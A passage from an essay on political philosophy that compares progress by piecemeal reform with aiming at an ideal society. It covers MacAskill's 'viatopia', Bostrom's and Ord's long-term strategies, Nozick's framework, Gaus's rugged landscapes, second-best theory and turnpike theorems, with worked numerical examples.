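Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) makes the related argument that a theory for an imperfect world requires an account of the ideal, because it has to cover cases in which people could reach a more just state in the long run only by sacrificing one generation. Popper would have refused the sacrifice, because he rejected treating one generation's misery as a means to the lasting happiness of later ones. Even someone willing to consider it would need to know only how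 great the sacrifice was, how much better the later state would be and how long it would last. In the earlier example, people gave up 15 units to raise every later period from 5 to 5.1, and whether 9 was also possible made no difference.

An ideal might still help reformers decide how far ahead to look. If every reform opens the way to others, they could go on comparing routes forever, and a target would at least give them a place to stop. Rawls gave the ideal roughly this role when he held that reform lacks an aim until someone has identified the ideal. Carroll (2016), in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, replies that people disagree about the ideal and about the assumptions and measures behind it, so they would not know which target to follow. He thinks an ideal could guide them only if they all judged societies from much the same perspective, which he finds implausible,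 or if they changed their moral views on a large scale. Sen's comparisons are less vulnerable to such disagreement, at least for gross injustices. But the further ahead reformers look, the more they have to compare unfamiliar societies, and people may not agree about those either.

### Progress without a final state

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose books include *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), distinguishes progress towards a goal from progress away from a starting point. Medicine is an example of the second kind. Doctors who learn to treat an infection have made progress because fewer people die of it, and they can know this without defining perfect health. Kitcher thinks moral progress works the same way. People solve the problems they actually have, and their solutions create new problems for their successors.

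If everything can be measured on one scale, it makes no difference whether we measure a society's progress from its starting point or toward an ideal. If the ideal is at 10, a society that rises from 1 to 4 is 3 points above where it started and 3 points closer to the ideal. But measuring from the start has an advantage, because nobody has to know where the ideal lies, or whether there is one.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there is no final state to find. He develops Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them. He thinks people will always have problems but can solve them with enough knowledge, and that each solution reveals further problems. A society that believed it had reached perfection would stop looking for its mistakes and so would keep them. He therefore considers it especially important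 to protect the means of correcting errors. Popper had defended democracy on similar grounds. He thought the main question in politics was how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, not who should rule, and valued elections because they let people remove a government without bloodshed.

Solving problems and correcting errors do not always make things better. Patrols that caught people escaping from slavery solved a problem for slave owners. A secret police force that corrects the errors in its files becomes better at persecution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* explains that anyone who claims that the human condition is improving needs an account of human well-being and a way to rank past and present conditions. Even one person's conditions can be difficult to rank, since someone may be less content after a setback but act with more autonomy. Ranking is harder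 still for a society that becomes both richer and less equal.

Kitcher answers that people can recognise genuine moral problems by including everyone affected in a well-informed discussion in which each person tries to understand the others. Such a discussion would condemn the slave patrols because the enslaved people would take part in it. This is a standard of value, although it describes how people should judge rather than what they should conclude. It is harder to apply to the distant future because people who don't yet exist cannot join the discussion, so others have to guess what they would say. Deutsch answers that moral beliefs can be objectively true or false, as scientific ones can. Correcting an error therefore means replacing a worse explanation with a better one, and the secret police have not corrected their worst error, which is their purpose.

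Both of them rely on a standard of value, but a standard need not include a destination, just as we can tell which of two numbers is larger although there is no largest number. However, they cannot leave the standard entirely open. By Kelly's standard, the number of choices people have, a new way to make a plague would be a gain unless he added that some choices are not worth having.

### Many large problems at once

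In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill sees much merit in piecemeal improvement but thinks it is insufficient for a period when many huge problems arrive together. He has in mind the development of superintelligence, artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans in every field. People would have to decide whether to speed it up so as to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and use the time to become wiser, more secure and better at coordinating. MacAskill argues that solving urgent problems one by one either cannot settle this choice or may favour quick gains over humanity's long-term flourishing.

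Popper's rule can settle the choice between slowing down and going ahead without any picture of an ideal society, because it ranks problems by the suffering they cause. Suppose, to simplify, that reformers count only deaths. Slowing down would delay cures, causing 5 million deaths, but it would also cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. That reduction would save 8 million lives on average, so they should slow down. If the reduction were only 0.05 points, it would save 4 million, and they should go ahead.

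The charge of favouring quick gains is harder to answer. Popper recommended his rule partly because misery is present and everyone can recognise it. People can count deaths from a disease, but they may never agree on whether the risk of catastrophe would fall by 0.1 points or 0.05, so they are likely to prioritise the disease. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. If their lives count, a far smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay, but a rule against suffering gives no reason to count them.

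The best reply is that reformers could first take up the problems that would destroy people's ability to find and correct later mistakes. Kelly's concern about interruptions supports this, as does Deutsch's about the means of correcting errors. Preventing extinction or a permanent tyranny would then take priority over fighting a disease that kills at a steady rate, because people who survive in a free society can still look for a cure. The rule gives reformers a reason to care about the distant future without saying what it should be like. It doesn't settle how many lives to risk for a small reduction in a remote danger, which still requires a judgement about value.

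A deeper difficulty is that Popper's method depends on changing a few things at a time and waiting to see the results. If new technologies transformed work, war and government within a few years, people could not tell which change had caused which effect, just as they could not under a utopian planner. They might also discover a mistake only when it was too late to reverse. Piecemeal reformers could respond by slowing some changes, trying them in one place first, and protecting free criticism and peaceful ways of removing governments. They would then be preserving the conditions for improvements that nobody can yet describe, which is close to aiming for what MacAskill calls viatopia.

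## Aiming for a good intermediate position

MacAskill's viatopia is the latest of three proposals to make an intermediate position the goal for humanity as a whole. Bostrom and Ord made the earlier two.

### Bostrom's sustainable trajectory

Bostrom sets out his version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He thinks people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and unable even to imagine the best outcomes, so they should protect and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. In the position he has in mind, people have far greater intelligence, knowledge and judgement than today, are far better at solving problems that need worldwide coordination, and have much more technology and physical resources. Getting there has not corrupted their values, and has improved them if possible.

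Coordination, technology and resources give people more futures to choose from. Knowledge and judgement help them foresee the results of each choice, and sound values make them want the good ones. A civilisation with all of these except sound values would be very effective at bringing about a bad future.

People usually call a society sustainable if it could stay as it is for a long time, but Bostrom thinks humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket could stay on the launch pad for years or drift in space for much longer, but in mid-air it is burning fuel and will soon run out. Its crew could make the fuel last longer by reducing the thrust until the rocket only just hovers, but it would still crash in the end. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

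Bostrom warns that the shortest route may not be safe, even though the comparison alone seems to recommend speed. Some technologies might be fatal to a civilisation that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, somebody in a large population would eventually use one. People have avoided this partly by luck, since the uranium or plutonium for a bomb is rare and expensive to produce. So whether more technology is good or bad depends on what else a civilisation has achieved. Engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but Bostrom concedes that nobody has solved the corresponding problem for humanity.

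### Ord's three stages and the long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) develops this idea into a strategy with three stages. Humanity first reaches what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best. It sets out to achieve its full potential only after that reflection.

Keeping the risk low is demanding. If the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving for about 69,000 years. People would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 14,000 per century to have an even chance of surviving a million years.

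Ord puts safety first because an existential catastrophe would prevent both later stages, whereas most questions about the ideal future can wait. In his view, other work would continue during the reflection, and many people might take little interest in it. People wouldn't have to answer every question before moving on, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before doing anything irreversible.

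MacAskill was already promoting the long reflection in interviews before Ord's book came out. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects excerpts from several of them. In one, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, with the risk of extinction close to zero and no attempt to settle other stars. In another, he suggests a million years. He thinks humanity has time for this because it may survive for billions of years, and 10,000 years out of even one billion is like seven hours in a life of eighty years.

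He also saw a political advantage. People who disagree about the best future might still agree to spend time finding out what it is, and could cooperate in the meantime. If they still disagreed at the end, they could compromise, for example by devoting one part of civilisation to art and achievement and another to pure bliss. Or they could divide up the universe and trade. MacAskill suggested that each of ten billion people might get a thousand galaxies. His later work with Moorhouse put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, which would give each person two.

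MacAskill thought that even if there are moral truths to discover, it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred systems that offer arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

### What counts as a viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of his *Viatopia* essay posted on an online forum, MacAskill (2026) treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia among several. He also no longer assumes that reflection must take long, because superintelligent systems could do so much thinking so quickly that it might soon be over.

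MacAskill's short definition of a viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. A footnote gives a more exact definition, under which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The expected value is the average value of the society's possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is a whole history, and the best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile, as in MacAskill's work with Moorhouse.

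Suppose that the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Here are four invented societies.

| Society | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 60% chance of 90, otherwise 0 | 54 | Yes |
| Modest | 40 for certain | 40 | No |
| Comfortable | 60 for certain | 60 | Yes |
| Perilous | 60% chance of 90, 5% chance of −100, otherwise 0 | 49 | No |

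Modest fails although nothing can go badly wrong there. Perilous has the same chance of a near-best future as Hopeful, but it fails because it also has a small chance of a terrible one. Comfortable gets the highest score although it has no chance of a near-best future, which has to be worth at least 90. It satisfies the footnote without being on track for a near-best future, so MacAskill's two definitions don't quite match.

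He offers a variant for people who don't think value can be measured on a numerical scale. In this version, a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Comfortable would not qualify, and Hopeful probably wouldn't either, since 60 per cent is not a very high probability.

Because outcomes are whole histories, a society's past can affect whether it qualifies. MacAskill mentions the view that no future can be near-best if a dictator, however benevolent, seized power to bring it about. On that view, the dictator's society in the earlier comparison might not qualify even if the freely built one did.

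The exact test also distinguishes viatopia from Bostrom's aim of minimising the risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose that one position gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of surviving to a future worth 40, while another gives it an 80 per cent chance of surviving to a future worth 70. The first is safer, but its expected value is 38, compared with 56 for the second. Bostrom could prefer the second only if he counted a permanent 40 as a catastrophe in itself. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures fell into two groups of sharply different value, but that people can also influence the long run in other ways.

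Planners who accept MacAskill's scale should try to raise the score whether it is above or below 50, rather than treat the pass mark of 50 as a target in its own right. Suppose that one policy would certainly produce a society worth 45, and another has a 30 per cent chance of producing one worth 60 but otherwise ends in extinction. Only the second could lead to a viatopia, but its expected value is 18, compared with 45 for the first.

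### Goods for any destination

To describe such a society, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, who used the term *primary goods* for things, such as freedom of thought and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that *societal primary goods* would similarly help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

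These goods would help people reach a bad destination as well as a good one. A rich, peaceful and scientifically advanced tyranny could have all five. MacAskill therefore adds conditions for steering toward a good destination. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, and people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win public debates over time. Decision procedures should help people achieve what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

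One of MacAskill's later proposals shows how a decision procedure could change where a society ends up without changing anyone's values. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he discusses goods that people care about for moral reasons, but only a little. Suppose each of a million people values a dollar spent on relieving poverty at a thousandth of a dollar spent on herself. None of them will give anything alone. But if they vote to tax everyone one dollar, each loses a dollar and gets a million dollars' worth of poverty relief, which she values as much as 1,000 dollars for herself. MacAskill thinks that even advanced AI might not make such agreements work without a government to enforce them, because each person gains by dropping out while the others pay.

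Stability and openness can conflict. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, points out that MacAskill wants to make certain processes permanent without making any particular outcome permanent. If lasting arrangements are easy to create, it is easier to entrench those processes but harder to prevent an outcome from being entrenched too. MacAskill agrees that there is a tension. He uses the term *lock-out* for entrenching a deliberately open-ended process, and gives the United States Constitution as an example. He also suggests a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, because the first settlers might gain a permanent advantage and society isn't yet ready to decide who should own space.

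The Constitution is a less reassuring example than he suggests. Its framers allowed amendments, but none before 1808 to the clause that protected the slave trade. People who design an open-ended process can still use it to shield their worst mistakes from correction.

### Nozick's framework for utopias

MacAskill names Nozick's framework for utopia as a possible viatopia. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He proposed a world of many communities, each free to pursue its own ideal, in which nobody may impose an ideal on others. A community could be communist, monastic or strictly traditional as long as its members chose it. The state would do little more than protect people's rights, including the right to leave their community.

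Nozick contrasted trying to design the best society in advance with starting from many attempts and filtering out the bad ones. In his framework, people do the filtering themselves by leaving communities that disappoint them and joining or copying those that work. MacAskill's version, which he calls a morally exploratory world, relies on the same mechanism, since he hopes that free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time.

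The filter works well only if people move for good reasons. They may leave an admirable community because a duller one has lower taxes, and if they can escape any tax by moving, agreements like the one about poverty relief will fail. Children and animals can't leave at all. Nozick saw the problem with children and thought they should at least learn about life elsewhere, but a community that mistreats its animals could still thrive. On the view described earlier, a single star system of misery is enough to keep a civilisation's score from rising above 50, so one such community could be enough to limit the whole framework's score in the same way.

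Movement between communities also creates a dilemma. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, classifies worlds of many communities by how well each one preserves its culture and how easily people and ideas can cross its borders. If cultures are weak and borders are open, one culture may replace all the others. If cultures are strong and borders are closed, each community becomes a sealed enclave. If cultures are weak and borders are closed, cultures decay and nothing from outside revives them. Nozick's framework needs strong cultures with open borders. Ramsahoye doesn't estimate how likely this combination is, but fears that advanced AI could upset it, either by making propaganda more persuasive or by helping governments block foreign ideas. He thinks sealed communities would lack something even if everyone in them were content, because nobody could compare the communities and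 learn from the best.

A commenter called Simon, replying to MacAskill, suggests a simpler filter. He would rely on markets, with rules against monopoly and taxes on harm to third parties, and let the future emerge from what people choose to buy and sell. Ord answers that economic theory supports a weaker conclusion. Under ideal conditions, markets reach an outcome in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off, but a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that standard. Markets can also lead to the best outcome, but only after a transfer of wealth that may have to be enormous. Simon agrees that redistribution is essential, but deciding how much to redistribute requires a view about what a good outcome would be.

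### Is a viatopia easier to describe than a utopia?

David Mathers, another commenter, asks why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. He argues that if they aren't, changing the target is useless or even harmful.

His objection has some historical support. Karl Marx declined to describe communist society in detail, but he did write about a transitional state on the way to it, which he called the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat. Lenin's party used this idea to justify one-party rule, with disastrous results.

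MacAskill's list isn't obviously easier to get right than a blueprint, either. If planners had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right about each of its ten items, they would get all ten right only about 3 per cent of the time. Some items also raise hard questions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and the economist Robin Hanson has his own doubts about the long reflection.

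The best answer to Mathers is that mistakes about an intermediate position should be easier to correct. If planners misjudge how much abundance people need but protect free debate, their successors can notice the error and fix it. Lenin's party, by contrast, closed newspapers and banned rival parties, so people could no longer correct its mistakes peacefully. People also have some evidence about which conditions help, but nothing comparable about utopias, because nobody has lived in one. Sen, for example, observed that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has suffered a major famine, which he attributed to the pressure that elections and newspapers put on governments.

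This answer supports some items on the list better than others. People know more about how free debate exposes a famine than about how to make better moral arguments prevail over several centuries.

### When the advice differs from piecemeal reform

Simon also points out that piecemeal reformers already pursue most of MacAskill's societal primary goods, and asks for cases where the two approaches would recommend different actions. Reformers who fight poverty, fund science and try to prevent war are improving humanity's position without needing the concept of viatopia. Charbel Raphael, in another reply to MacAskill, sees no need to choose between the two approaches. He would combine local experiments in better ways of living, a budget for the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared culture that gives people a direction without dictating the destination.

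The approaches can recommend different choices when goods conflict, as in MacAskill's example of whether to speed up AI or slow it down. Earlier, Popper's rule could settle the question by counting deaths. Suppose now that a delay would cause 5 million deaths by postponing cures and wouldn't change the risk of catastrophe. But it would give people time to agree on who should control the technology, and this would raise the average value of the futures in which humanity survives from 10 to 12. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the expected value of the future would rise from 8 to 9.6. Someone aiming for viatopia would then have a strong reason to delay. Piecemeal reformers would count the 5 million deaths against the delay and see no reason for it unless they could foresee suffering that the agreement would prevent.

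Simon therefore has his example, but the extra 1.6 points are only a guess about the whole future, and they are weighed against deaths that doctors could count.

The framework doesn't settle whether to slow down AI development either. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill supports slowing down, or even pausing, once AI systems can do AI research themselves. He expects progress to be fastest and most dangerous then, but people would also have better evidence and more help from AI. He suggests that a panel of experts, including some sceptics, could announce when AI had reached this point, and that countries could then hold a convention to decide what to do.

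He opposes an immediate ban on training more capable systems. He thinks the few leading companies are surprisingly sensible, and that a ban would let less scrupulous rivals catch up. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips during the ban, so progress would be even faster if somebody broke it. Someone who shares his aim but rejects these predictions would have reason to support a ban.

Tristan Katz, who also replied to MacAskill on the forum, thinks the priority is to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and worries that writing about a good future after superintelligence will give readers the wrong idea. He compares such writing to promoting a good nuclear future just before the bomb was invented, without saying that the bomb should wait. Jonas Hallgren replies that delay may not be possible, and that people find it easier to act on a picture of a better future than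 on a prohibition. Both points affect how to present viatopia, but the safer, better-controlled transition Katz wants is itself an intermediate position.

### Who holds power

Mathers also complains that MacAskill's essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. The omission matters because a dictator could preserve most of the items on the list for as long as he liked and abolish them whenever he changed his mind.

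Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports that MacAskill now sees who holds power, and how widely it is shared, as two of the key questions about viatopia. He favours spreading power widely because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He also thinks people who win total power tend to be worse than average, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were. Rulers without equals hear fewer objections, so they are less likely to improve their views.

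He acknowledges a serious case on the other side. If many people could each cause a catastrophe, having fewer powerful people might reduce the danger. Suppose that each independent power has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction. Under a single ruler, the chance of survival is 98 per cent but the future is worth only 20, so the expected value is 19.6. With ten powers, the chance of survival is 82 per cent, and if they correct one another and reach a future worth 70, the expected value is 57. With 17 powers the expected value falls just below 50, and with more than about 60 it is lower than under the single ruler. On these assumptions, it is best to have a few powers, but no more than are needed for them to correct one another.

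MacAskill applies similar reasoning to governments. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the development of superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000. In practice the chances would not be independent, since the same technology and crises would affect all five countries. He therefore prefers a project run by several democracies to one run by the United States alone, but is unsure whether either would be better than leaving development to private companies under regulation.

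MacAskill promised further essays on what viatopia would be like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists his articles up to late April 2026, and no other title there is about viatopia. Several are about international AI projects, and one is about a convention like the one he describes in the interview.

### The destination inside the test

The 50 per cent test requires a scale of value, so people can't apply it without some theory of how good different end states are. MacAskill's earlier figures were an 80 per cent chance of survival and 10 per cent of the best feasible value for survivors. On those figures, the present world scores 8 per cent, far short of a viatopia. If survivors could expect 80 per cent of that value instead, as on an easygoing moral view, it would score 64 per cent and already be a viatopia. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about today's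 institutions and on the probability of every possible future, but disagree about whether humanity still needs to reach a viatopia.

MacAskill's variants don't remove the problem, since nobody can tell whether a near-best outcome is very likely without some idea of which outcomes are near-best. Planners can partly avoid it by looking for changes that raise the score on every plausible view, even if the score itself differs from view to view. This is like Sen's method of comparing societies without reference to an ideal one. A lower risk of extinction doesn't qualify, because it lowers the score on views according to which the future will contain more misery than happiness. Better moral understanding is a safer choice, because people who want to prevent misery need it as much as people who want to create happiness.

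A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks whether society should aim for "Viatopia 'all the way down'", always keeping its options open in case the grand vision it chose turned out to be a narrow mistake. But a society that never moves on gets only the value of life in the intermediate position. If that life is worth 40 and the society is certain to stay there, it fails MacAskill's test, however many excellent futures it could have chosen. If that life is worth 95, the society has already reached a near-best future, though its people may never be sure of it.

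## When the best next step depends on the destination

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, although drivers in neighbouring Norway and Finland kept to the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Changing over a few drivers at a time would have killed people, so the whole country switched early one Sunday morning in September. Over years of preparation, cities bought buses with doors on the right, and workers put up signs that nobody could use yet. Anyone who judged these steps by their effect on traffic at the time would have rejected them.

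Simmons had cases like these in mind when he argued against Sen that reformers need to know where they are going. How much his argument matters depends on how common such cases are. Some political philosophers and welfare economists think they are very common. But economists who study growth have found conditions under which they almost never arise, because over a long enough period the best plan follows much the same route whatever end state people want.

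### Two peaks and a valley

The philosopher Gerald Gaus modelled the problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He imagined all possible societies laid out so that similar ones are neighbours, and gave each a height according to how just it is. A society that always moves to a higher neighbour, and stops when it has none, is *hill-climbing*. Hill-climbing will find the peak if there is only one, but on a rugged landscape, which has several, it may stop at a low one.

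Here is a small rugged landscape of six societies in a row.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

A society that starts at 3 and accepts only improvements moves to 5 and stops, because both neighbours are lower. To reach 9, it would have to pass through 4 and 2. Suppose it can move one position per period. Over *T* periods, staying at 5 is worth 5*T*. Moving to 9 yields 4, 2 and 6 in the first three periods and 9 in each period after that, for a total of 12 + 9(*T* − 3), or 9*T* − 15. Staying is better over three periods, by 15 to 12, but moving is better over four, by 21 to 20, and its lead grows by 4 with each further period.

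People at 5 have a reason to cross the valley even if they don't know about the 9. If they have at least seven periods, going only as far as 6 is worth 6*T* − 6, which is more than the 5*T* they would get by staying, and from 6 they can reach 9 by hill-climbing. They do need to know that there is higher ground beyond the valley and roughly how bad the crossing will be. Sen's comparisons of neighbouring societies wouldn't give them all of this, but they don't need a description of the ideal.

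Now suppose that people who set out must go all the way and can never return, and that the far end is worth 9 with probability *p* and otherwise 2. Over 100 periods, crossing is worth 206 + 679*p* on average and staying is worth 500, so crossing is better on average only if *p* is above about 0.43. A longer future barely lowers this threshold, which never falls below three in seven. Crossing is so risky because people must commit to the whole journey. If they could stop at 6, they would get 594 without gambling on the far end.

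Gaus would say that nobody can supply *p*. In his view, people can predict how a society slightly different from their own would work, but have no useful probabilities for distant ones.

### Where the valleys come from

Gaus took his account of ruggedness from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who modelled how an organism's fitness depends on its genes. Kauffman's model has *N* features, and the contribution of each depends on *K* of the others. If *K* is zero, every feature contributes independently, so a change that helps will help whatever the other features are, and the landscape has one peak. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing one feature alters the contribution of every other, so the heights of neighbouring points on the landscape are unrelated.

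Suppose a society has ten institutions, each of which can take two forms. There are 1,024 possible combinations, and each has ten neighbours that differ from it in one institution. If the heights are unrelated, each combination has a 1 in 11 chance of being a peak, meaning it is higher than all its neighbours, so we should expect about 93 peaks. Even in this most rugged case, a single reform can improve most combinations. But a society that keeps making such reforms will end up on a peak, and only one of the roughly 93 peaks is the highest.

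Real societies presumably lie between these extremes. *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus 2018), a reply to critics, cites Elinor and Vincent Ostrom's fieldwork on how communities govern themselves. The Ostroms found that the rules of an institution depend strongly on one another and on local conditions, so changing one rule can lead to very different outcomes.

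### Gaus's Choice

When the nearby improvement and the ideal lie in different directions, people face what Gaus calls the Choice. They can accept a fairly certain gain in justice that makes their society less like the ideal, or give up that gain to pursue an ideal they know much less about. Gaus adapts an example from the social scientist Scott Page, using invented scores. A society can leave each of four kinds of decision to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote, which allows 81 combinations. Here are four of them, scored by someone whose ideal is a democratic form of market socialism.

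| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Voters choose public goods | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Officials set incomes | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Letting people vote on public goods brings the society closer to the ideal but lowers its score, because the rich can use their market incomes to sway the vote. Putting officials in charge of incomes makes the distribution fairer, but Gaus supposes that it moves the society away from self-government by handing the economy to experts.

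We are uncertain how any of the intermediate societies would work, and the ideal is even further away, so Gaus asks how anyone can be so sure it is worth 100. He expects that people who got closer would drastically revise their opinion of it. He objects less to crossing valleys than to crossing them based on such a guess.

The Choice also depends on how people judge which societies are similar. Someone else might see a society where officials set incomes as a step towards one where voters do, since both take the decision away from the market. On that view, the reform that brings the gain from 50 to 60 also moves society towards the ideal. If we instead count the institutions that differ, the present society and the one where officials set incomes each differ from the ideal in three, so the reform leaves society no nearer to the ideal and no further from it.

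Gaus finds hope in this, because others who see the same institutions differently can show people stuck on a low peak the nearby improvements they have missed. But people with very different outlooks tend to dismiss each other. A militant atheist and an evangelical Christian may never exchange an idea directly, but if the Christian listens to a Catholic scientist, who listens to a broad-minded secular scientist, who in turn listens to the atheist, ideas can travel between them. Gaus therefore favours an open society, in which such chains can form, over a society that unites behind one ideal.

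Critics have questioned whether the Choice is as common as he claims. Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, grants that it exists but thinks people can often pursue both aims. A school can try to end bullying altogether while also improving how it handles the cases that still occur. In his example, the head teacher sets up a committee for each task and both run out of money, but a larger budget would remove this conflict over resources. His reply doesn't cover cases in which the nearby improvement itself prevents the better one, as the employers' insurance scheme did in the earlier example.

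David Wiens goes further in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2018), arguing that Gaus relies so heavily on the image of finding a way through mountains that he neglects how philosophers justify ideals and overlooks how much his own open society resembles an ideal. Gaus answers that the landscape is now a formal model and no longer a metaphor, just as game theory no longer depends on the board games that inspired it. He adds that the Choice can't arise if we only rank societies, as Wiens's simpler model does, because a ranking doesn't show which societies are close together. This is a good defence of including distance in the model, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure the distance between two whole societies well enough to know when they face the Choice.

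### The second best

Economists had found a similar difficulty sixty years earlier. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster considered an economy that must meet several conditions to reach its best outcome, such as having no monopolies and making polluters pay for the damage they do. They showed that if it can't meet one of these conditions, it may do better by not meeting the others either.

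Suppose a single company makes all of a country's cement, and its smoke harms the neighbours. Buyers will take *q* tonnes at a price of 20 − *q*. Each tonne costs 8 to make and does 4 worth of damage. The net benefit to society is the cement's value to buyers minus the costs of production and smoke, which comes to 8*q* − *q*²/2. The government could break up the monopoly, so that competition drives the price down to the cost of production. It could also impose a tax of 4 per tonne to cover the damage.

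| Reform | Tonnes made | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 30 |
| Break up the monopoly | 12 | 24 |
| Tax the smoke | 4 | 24 |
| Both | 8 | 32 |

The monopolist makes little cement to keep the price high, and this also limits the smoke. Either reform alone lowers the net benefit from 30 to 24, but together they raise it to 32. A government that copies the ideal economy one feature at a time makes matters worse before it makes them better, while one that judges each reform by its immediate results changes nothing and misses the gain of 2. A government can avoid the temporary loss by passing both laws on the same day, as Sweden moved all its drivers at once. Whether people are stuck therefore depends partly on how much they can change at one time.

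Nobody can judge a reform without knowing what surrounds it. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an economy violates two or more of the conditions for the best outcome, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when a government can't achieve either the best outcome or the second best, it should usually still meet the ideal conditions piecemeal. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, because the effect of any one change on welfare depends on its context.

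This counts against reformers who follow general rules, whether the rules come from an ideal or from a theory of piecemeal improvement, but it doesn't show that piecemeal reform usually fails. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, objects to general rules for piecemeal gains in efficiency partly because the models behind them make false assumptions and include only a few of the economy's actual defects. But he also thinks practical advice needs narrower goals than the welfare of the whole community, a view closer to Popper's advice than to a blueprint. The theorem may also apply outside economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that it bears on which moral principles a society should try to put into practice, not only on which policies would serve them.

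### The turnpike

In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described a case in which the destination hardly matters. They asked how a planner should build up an economy's stock of goods if people want a particular mix of them at some future date. One mix grows faster than any other. They found that unless the date is close, the planner should move to that mix early, let it grow, and convert it to the desired one only near the end, whatever the desired mix is. "It is exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads," they wrote (reprinted in Trélat and Zuazua, 2014, *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control*). A turnpike is an American toll road. It may be out of the way for a short trip, but on a long one it saves drivers time, even if they have to go a little further at each end.

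Suppose the fastest-growing mix grows by 3 per cent a period, the mix people want grows by 2 per cent, and converting to the faster mix and back wastes a fifth of the stock. After 23 periods, the faster growth has made up for the waste, and the detour leaves people with more of the mix they want. People who want a different final mix but face similar figures should spend those periods in the same way.

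In *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) trace the idea back to Ramsey, whose savers approach bliss. They define a lasting state as a turnpike if, for any margin around it, however narrow, there is a limit on how much time the best paths spend outside that margin. The limit must be the same for paths of every length and from every starting point that the theorem covers. In a stronger version, the distance from the turnpike at time *t* on a path of length *T* is at most *C*(*ρᵗ* + *ρ*ᵀ⁻ᵗ), where *C* is a constant and *ρ* is a number below 1. If *C* is 1 and *ρ* is 0.5, the path is within 0.01 of the turnpike except during the first seven periods and the last seven. Those 14 periods make up over a quarter of a 50-period path, but less than 0.3 per cent of a 5,000-period path.

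Faulwasser and Grüne's main example is a fishery that can support a stock of up to 5 units. Whether the stock starts at 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5, the best plan is to bring it to 2.75, hold it there, and fish it down at the end, when any fish left in the water no longer count. They then change the formula that scores the fishing and try two different endings, one that rewards a large final stock and one that requires a final stock of exactly 3. The new formula raises the turnpike, the level at which the best plan holds the stock, from 2.75 to about 3.64. The turnpike is the same with either ending, and the paths differ mainly in how they leave it.

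### Saving for different endings

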